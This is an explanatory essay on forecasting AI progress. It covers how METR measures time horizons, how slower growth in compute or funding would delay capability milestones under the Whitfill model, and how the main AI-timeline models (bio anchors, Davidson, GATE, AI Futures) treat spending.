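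Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that, in the second case, capabilities slow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of capabilities. They measured capabilities by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

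### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests them on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on the same tasks or estimates how long they would need. For each system it then fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) describes in a post on its modelling choices:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

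Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/s), which is always shorter than h. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR timed had little background on each task, so the right comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Horizons differ greatly between fields, and AI systems do worse on messy work than on tasks a computer can score.

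In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### The model

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the gain from better algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

The second is a standard economic model of research, with experiment compute E as the only input:

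dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms get better, each further percentage improvement therefore takes more experiment compute. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the level where A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

(Growth rates here are continuous, so growth of 3.55 times a year counts as ln 3.55, or 1.27.)

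Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the developer's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total, g. Substituting the result for A gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

This is proportional to g as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates over that period. They estimated OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that it grew each year by nearly the same factor as the horizons of its models.

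Those two trends are weak evidence by themselves, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years have proportional growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The paper therefore looks for evidence on γ in cases where algorithms did not change.

### A check on two model families

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. If A is fixed, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line with slope γ. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

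A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but the trend flattened at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama size on the same text, so larger models saw less text per parameter. Developers of the models in METR's trend probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have produced the same prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949.

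The estimated slope is 0.454, so training with ten times as much compute and the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The slope also implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, in line with other estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the check decisive, since it covers only two model families. Both families also date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best models.

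### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizons using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown begins. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about three and a half doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, and all of those extra doublings could come during the slowdown.

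OpenAI has since raised its planned computing spending from the $350bn in The Information's headline. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600bn by 2030. But the model's results depend on how fast compute grows, and a larger total can still involve slow growth if much of the money is spent early. The $600bn plan probably means that spending grows only about 1.45 times a year. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, OpenAI's compute would about double annually, well below the past rate.

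### From 3.55 times a year to 1.4

The effect of a funding limit is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that horizons double every four months while compute grows 3.55 times a year, and that compute growth then drops to 1.4 times a year. The doubling time lengthens by the ratio of the two growth rates:

4 months × ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 ≈ 15 months

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes

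log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At the old pace that is a little over one year, and at the new pace it is more than four. Smaller slowdowns cost much less:

| Growth in compute, per year | What could cause it | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3.55 | old trend continues | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| × 2.5 | compute follows recent chip sales | 5.5 months | 1.6 years |
| × 2.0 | OpenAI spends $600bn by 2030 | 7 months | 2.0 years |
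| × 1.7 | budgets grow 20% a year | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| × 1.4 | budgets stay level | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| × 1.2 | budgets stay level and chips improve slowly | 28 months | 7.8 years |

A developer could slightly reduce the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. If it doubled training's share of its research compute from 10% to 20%, training compute would double and experiment compute would fall by 11%. With the paper's slope and an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon would be about 30% longer. This one-time gain equals roughly six months of progress when horizons double every 15 months.

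### Researchers and diminishing returns

Algorithms also depend on people. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of the model in which research combines experiment compute with labour L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

One estimate puts α at 0.67, which gives labour twice the weight of compute. If that is right and OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

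Labour makes more difference when compute growth slows further. With the same figures, a fall in compute growth from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year lengthens the doubling time from four months to between ten and eleven. The step from 16 to 167 hours then takes three years, compared with more than four if labour is ignored. However, a developer whose budget has levelled off could not hire at that pace for long. If hiring slows as much as compute growth does, the step again takes more than four years.

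The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less. A curve that allows for this fits the points slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though an extra parameter would improve the fit in any case. If returns do diminish, the delays in the main forecast are too short. Under OpenAI's 2025 plan, for example, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two. Each milestone would require more compute, so more milestones would fall in the period of slow compute growth.

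### Horizons have grown faster than compute

The paper's data end in 2025. In January 2026 METR published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks:

| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |

In the paper's data for OpenAI, horizons grew by about the same factor as research compute, but they have not kept that proportion since 2024. That would have required compute to grow about 17-fold a year, but OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after sixfold growth in 2023.

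Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. With the old tasks, METR's doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the rest.

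In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The correction hardly affects the trend. Horizons doubled about eight times in two years, and lowering the most recent ones by 20% removes only a third of a doubling, so the doubling time rises from 89 days to about 92.

Estimates for single models are much less certain. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public AI-research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

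*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a time horizon of around a work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes two more doublings, which would take about eight months at a four-month doubling time and two and a half years at a 15-month doubling time.

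The faster trend is most likely due to the new way of training reasoning models. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up at about the time these models appeared in 2024. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind.

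Compute for reinforcement learning could also grow much faster than total compute for a while. If post-training rose from its old share of about 1% of a run's compute to half, it would grow 50-fold even if the run stayed the same size. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The reported doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which shows little sign of a slowdown yet.

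The four-year figure in the example above depends on what caused the recent speedup. Suppose that compute explains only the old 196-day doubling time, and something else shortened it to four months. If compute growth falls to 1.4 times a year and the other source contributes as much as before, horizons double about every seven months and the step from 16 to 167 hours takes two years. If the other source runs out too, the doubling time rises to two years and the same step takes almost seven years. The four-year figure falls between these cases.

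### Could AI researchers replace experiment compute?

The main objection to the model is that it leaves out AI systems that do research. With enough skilled systems of this kind, a developer might choose better experiments, run smaller ones or get more from old results, and so keep improving algorithms without many more chips. Whitfill and colleagues concede that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster on the same hardware. They cite Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) on this possibility.

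METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026, and found evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

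Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

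Training compute is also only part of what goes into research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the speed of AI progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once he counts the growth in research compute. If he is right, part of the Whitfill model would still hold, because its central variable is research compute rather than the compute of a single training run.

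The same formula gives an idea of how much AI labour a developer would need in a funding slowdown. Suppose that research compute grows 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. To keep software progress on its old path, labour would have to grow an additional 2.1-fold each year, on top of its previous growth:

(3.55/1.4)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 2.1

That is a lot for human hiring but perhaps not for AI systems. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do. If the 12-fold figure were right, progress under the formula would be almost four times as fast even with no extra research compute, which is about twice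 the acceleration METR measured.

The formula may also be too optimistic in assuming that more labour can always make up for less compute. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and researchers can only find that out by training a large model. If many important ideas are like this, extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test them. These AI researchers also run on chips, so a flat budget would limit how many of them a developer could run.

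AI systems still seem weak at the parts of research where judgement matters most. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the length of task that its systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. An AI that writes code quickly but chooses experiments badly increases the demand for compute to run experiments.

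Infobae reports that METR found no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year, so its progress is poor evidence of how research would go on a flat budget. The evidence so far is enough to reject a model in which only compute matters, but not to show how much progress AI labour would produce once compute stopped growing quickly.

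### The slowdown would arrive late

Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that horizons respond to compute immediately, but Greenblatt expects a lag. In a comment on *Slowdown After 2028*, he wrote that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

Greenblatt gave two reasons. First, developers need time to learn how to use a much larger training system, including how to find suitable data and keep the run from failing, so some of the benefit of the last big systems comes years after they open. Second, when experiment compute stops growing, algorithmic progress runs into diminishing returns only gradually. He guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies that are no longer expanding at full speed could make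 better use of their existing staff and chips.

The research equation shows what this guess implies. If experiment compute stays constant, the growth rate of algorithms falls from its starting value g₀ according to

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

and halves after 1/(β × g₀) years. With algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, g₀ is 1.25, and halving after two and a half years means that β is about 0.3. Whitfill and colleagues put the adjustment time at months. For progress to halve in eight months, β would have to be about 1.2, so that ideas become harder to find four times as quickly as on Greenblatt's guess. Neither figure comes from direct measurement of a research programme with frozen compute.

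Because of the lag, a funding limit might not delay the nearest milestones. If horizons keep doubling every four months for two years after compute slows, they double six times, from 16 hours to about 1,000, or half a working year. The one-month milestone would then arrive on time, and the 15-month doubling time would delay only later ones. The lag would also apply if budgets recovered, so the old pace would not return immediately.

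### Less new text for each extra FLOP

Even where compute keeps growing, it may improve capabilities less than it used to, because developers are running out of human-written text. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that they will run out sooner than the usual rules suggest because of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. These models need less compute but more text to reach a given quality.

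Meta found that its dense Llama 3 model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needed about 40 tokens per parameter for the best use of compute. A model that activates one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many for each active parameter, or 240. Since compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, the text required is

tokens ≈ √(240 × compute / 6)

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Text needed (tokens) |
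|---|---|---|
| Possible on Abilene, 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 400 trillion |
| Possible on a $140bn system, 2028 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1,400 trillion |

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before filtering, and the largest training sets that developers had disclosed by early 2025 contained 36 to 40 trillion. Developers can use the same text more than once. In a 2023 experiment, training on the same text five times worked almost as well as training on five times as much new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times would cover half of what the 2026 run needs. The 2028 run would need 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, close to the point where repetition stops helping.

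Commenters on the post doubted that even this much repetition would work. The experiment used fewer than a trillion tokens. A much larger collection already contains many texts that explain the same thing in different words, so another pass may teach the model less. Selecting better data could partly make up for this, since the same study found that repeating the better half of a dataset beat using all of it once. Video and synthetic data could supply some of the missing training data, but their benefits are less certain.

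In the Whitfill model's terms, scarce text lowers γ, the return on extra compute, so the forecast with diminishing returns is more relevant. A 2,000-fold increase in compute over the decades after 2028 would also improve pre-training less than the increase from 2022 to 2028 did, because developers will already have used most of the good text.

Reinforcement learning is the most promising way around the shortage of text, because a model can learn from its own attempts instead. Nesov was sceptical of it in April 2025. He cited an experiment in which models trained this way did better when they had only a few attempts at each problem, but the same models without this training caught up after somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training mostly made existing skills more reliable. However, the 50% horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025,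 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, which makes this less of a practical limit than it looked. Greater reliability can itself produce long horizons, since a task of many steps fails if one step goes wrong, so it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning can go on replacing text.

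## How a funding limit changes forecasts of AI timelines

Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive compare the compute needed to train such a system with the compute that developers will have. Nobody knows how much is needed, so the forecaster assigns probabilities to amounts spanning many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The forecaster also projects how much compute the largest training run will use each year. The chance that advanced AI is possible by 2035, for example, is the total probability of the amounts that the largest run will have reached by then. A funding limit delays the year in which developers can afford any amount they have not yet reached, but it doesn't change how much compute is needed.

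Ajeya Cotra used this method in her 2020 "biological anchors" report. Epoch AI splits her forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and when someone could afford it. Cotra answered the first mainly by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, and the second by projecting chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

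### If the threshold were known

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an advanced AI system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that the largest run reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. Compute then has to grow another 20-fold. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

ln 20 / ln g

At the old pace of 3.55 times a year, compute takes 2.4 years to grow the roughly 20-fold required, and the system arrives in about 2030. If budgets stay level and compute grows only 1.4 times a year, the wait is 8.9 years and the system arrives in about 2037. If budgets rise slowly and compute grows 1.55 times a year, the wait is 6.8 years and the system arrives in about 2035.

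The delay also depends on how far away the threshold is when growth slows. Level budgets lengthen the wait from about six months to two years if the system needs 10²⁹ FLOP, and from 8 years to 29 if it needs 10³³ FLOP.

These figures leave out better algorithms, which reduce the compute a system needs. The next table gives the wait in years for the 10³⁰ FLOP system in three cases. In the first, algorithms stop improving after 2028. In the second, they improve threefold a year regardless of compute growth. In the third, they start at that pace but slow in proportion to compute growth, as in the main model of Whitfill and colleagues.

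| Growth in compute, per year | No algorithmic progress | Algorithms × 3 a year | Algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3.55 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| × 1.55 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| × 1.4 | 8.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

If training budgets stay flat, the same system arrives six and a half years, ten months or three and a half years later, depending on how algorithms progress.

### Spending in the main forecasting models

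Cotra's forecast already included a funding limit, but it would take effect only in the mid-2040s. She assumed that developers would spend about $1bn on the largest training run in 2025 and that this would double every two and a half years until it reached about $200bn. After that, spending would grow only 3% a year, roughly in line with the economy. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

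Cotra's spending path has held up well so far. A training run on all of Abilene in 2026 would cost about $2.3bn, less than twice what the path gives for that year. Her larger error was about algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that John Crox checked the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. They had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the data showed a threefold improvement each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, so any given increase took little more than half the expected time.

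A funding limit looks less severe after this correction. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year while algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, which is faster than Cotra expected with rising budgets.

In Davidson's takeoff model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, spending depends on what AI has achieved. Investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. After that, world spending on AI computing doubles every three years, and the largest training run uses a rising share of the world's chips until that share reaches a ceiling. In a simplified version of the model, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while the share is rising and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Spending on a single run cannot exceed about 1% of world output.

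Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 for AGI (artificial general intelligence), compared with 2053 for Cotra's method. AGI here means AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Faster spending growth accounts for only about two years of the difference, although Davidson replaced Cotra's eventual growth rate of 3% a year with about 26%. One reason is that AGI usually arrives in his simulations before spending gets near the 1% ceiling. About six years come from AI speeding up research and economic growth before it reaches AGI, which also makes more money available for chips. When Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030.

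Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), calculates investment instead of assuming it. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI and other investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Full automation is worth so much in the model that the planner invests enormous sums immediately. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal investment for 2025 was $25tn, or 24% of world output. The five largest hyperscalers invested $416bn that year, about a sixtieth as much.

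Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic. They first assumed that AI investors capture only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together these changes lowered initial investment to about 15% of world output, still far above anything investors have offered. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap, and treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. An equally plausible explanation is that the model omits much of what limits real budgets, since it has no lenders, interest rates or competing companies.

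With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, but this date depends on how much the planner is willing to spend. The model does raise the price of computing when the planner buys a lot of it quickly. Users can also cap the size of the largest training run. The paper suggests this option for studying regulation, but the cap could also represent a funding limit.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes its newer model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's threshold is the "automated coder" milestone, the point where AI could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating time horizons, rather than taking a threshold from biology. It also projects the developer's compute and workforce, whose growth may slow as the company reaches limits on investment, chips, energy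 and hiring.

The change from the group's earlier model shows roughly how much those inputs matter. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a similar but more demanding milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the delay, and counting experiment compute as an input to research accounts for another. The largest part, about two years, comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. However, the one-year delay from slower growth is for a moderate slowdown, and flat budgets would cause a longer one.

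Other assumptions can move the AI Futures model's dates much further. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to a setting that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that setting alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The shape of the time-horizon curve therefore matters at least as much to the model's forecasts as the developer's budget.

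### If the threshold is unknown

A second example, also with illustrative inputs, allows for uncertainty about the threshold. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute has a 25% chance of crossing it, if earlier increases have not. When compute grows by a factor of g a year, the chance of crossing the threshold in any one year is

1 − 0.75^(log₁₀ g)

At 3.55 times a year, compute goes through 0.55 of a tenfold step each year:

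| Growth in compute, per year | Tenfold steps per year | Yearly chance | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3.55 | 0.55 | 15% | 4.4 years |
| × 1.55 | 0.19 | 5% | 13 years |
| × 1.4 | 0.15 | 4% | 16 years |

If compute keeps growing at the old pace from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 and then grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, the chance of advanced AI by the end of 2028 is 27%. The chance by the end of 2035 is 46%, compared with 76% if the old pace had continued. The slowdown moves the median date from spring 2031 to the end of 2037.

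By the same arithmetic, the roughly 2,000-fold increase in compute between 2022 and 2028 has a 61% chance of success. If it fails, another 2,000-fold increase would have the same chance, but it would take about 23 years if budgets stayed level.

### During the surge or much later

Several writers have argued on similar grounds that advanced AI will probably arrive either during the current surge in spending or much later. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, has made this argument, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that several of the gains driving current progress can happen only once. Nesov argues that if AI has not crossed an important threshold by the time growth in compute slows, its chance of crossing it in any given year will be lower.

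The argument assumes that compute is the main driver of progress. If progress depends instead on effective compute, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then a yearly chance of 15% during the surge falls to 9% rather than 4% once budgets level off. Advanced AI would then come somewhat later rather than much later. Aschenbrenner's argument can still apply, because the number of researchers and experiments has surged along with the chips. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the yearly chance drops to 4% again, though this might take a few years because of the lag that Greenblatt expects.

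New methods could also make progress less dependent on compute. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Cotra's report by arguing that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no such change of method had happened by 2026, and progress still came mainly from scaling up. This is evidence that compute has driven progress so far, but it is weaker evidence about a period when scaling has become too expensive and researchers have more reason to look for new methods.

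The argument also depends on the surge being able to reach the threshold. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year for the eight years to 2028, that falls to about 1.5 × 10³² FLOP, still 3,000 times the largest run in the example. On that guess, a surge that ends in 2028 stops too early. Reaching the threshold would take another three and a half years at the old pace. With flat budgets, it would take about five and a half years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or almost 13 if they slowed along with compute.

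Davidson's uncertainty about the threshold covers many orders of magnitude, so the guess is not a strong reason to expect the surge to fail. It does show how much the result depends on the equal 25% chances. A forecaster who puts most of the probability just beyond 2028's largest run would see little chance of advanced AI during the surge but a substantial chance in the years after it, even with slow growth. A funding limit hardly changes the forecast of someone who thinks the threshold is very close. If budgets levelled off when advanced AI was one year away, and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the limit would delay advanced AI by about eight months.

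Another premise is that partial success would not bring in more money. In Davidson's model it does, because investors spend more once AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values 20% of those tasks at roughly $10tn a year, which puts 6% at about $3tn. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $118bn in autumn 2026. Revenue is only part of the value that customers get, but investors have clearly not waited for AI to reach the 6% level. The model would allow a second surge in investment after the present one if AI reached that level later.

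With its uncertainty option on, GATE models how training results affect funding. Its planner starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation. Each larger training run shows how many tasks AI can do at that scale, and the planner discards the relationships that the result contradicts. Investment then rises after good results and falls after disappointing ones. Edelman and Ho expect real investors to behave similarly, funding one step at a time.

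Even if AI were a large success, the surge could not continue at its present pace indefinitely. If the cost of the largest system reached $770bn in 2030 and kept growing by a factor of 2.35 a year, it would pass $12tn, a tenth of today's world output, in 2033. After that, spending could keep growing quickly only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. But if the surge lasted until the end of 2033 instead of 2028, the example would have five more years with a 15% chance each of crossing the threshold. A world that had not crossed it by 2028 would then have a 55% chance of doing so by the end of 2033. When the surge ends therefore matters a great deal, and depends on how useful AI becomes along the way.

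The link between results and funding also works in the other direction. If investors stop paying because AI has disappointed them, this is itself a sign that the threshold is far away. Suppose that it is equally likely to be near or far, and that funding fails in 20% of the cases where it is near and 60% of those where it is far. Once funding has failed, the chance that the threshold is near is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

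The forecaster should then expect a longer wait than slower compute growth alone would cause. The forecaster would learn much less about the threshold from a banking crisis unrelated to AI, even if it cut budgets by as much.

### What forecasts from 2026 assume

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters make different assumptions about whether rapid growth will continue. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on progress as fast as technically feasible. At the end of 2025, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo put his median for the automated coder in 2030, and his colleague Eli Lifland put his in mid-2032. Both chose later dates than the group's model gave with their own settings. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027 and 2085, a range wide enough to allow for a long stall in funding.

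Revenue growth is one of the things Kokotajlo said would change his forecast. He would expect AI sooner if revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20bn a year at the end of 2025. The $118bn for OpenAI and Anthropic is almost six times as much, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. By Kokotajlo's test, revenue growth in 2026 points to earlier dates. It also makes a collapse in funding before 2028 less likely.

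METR's simpler model gives a similar date to Lifland's, about 2032, but for 99% automation of AI research and development, a more demanding milestone than automated coding. The philosopher Toby Ord is more cautious about the inputs and expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. If he is right, forecasts that extend the 2024 to 2026 trend will give dates that are too early, even without a crash.

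The median expert in a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption the median would be later, because AGI might arrive after 2100 or never. The survey also uses a demanding definition of AGI, so disagreement about the speed of progress explains only part of the 18-year gap between this date and METR's. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, for example, the median was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question described the milestone.

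Forecasters rarely publish a separate AI timeline for what happens if funding collapses. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues comes closest, but it follows OpenAI's 2025 spending plan, under which budgets keep growing. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that investment and compute can stay on trend until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously can combine the two cases. In the second example, the chance of advanced AI by the end of 2035 was 76% if the old pace continued and 46% if budgets levelled off after 2028. With a 30% chance of level budgets, the overall figure is

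0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 46% = 67%

The median date moves by about a year, from spring 2031 to spring 2032, far less than the six and a half years between the two cases. A modest chance of a funding limit therefore changes the median little but makes very late dates much more likely. Developers also paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons, and such pauses can delay advanced AI even when there is enough money.
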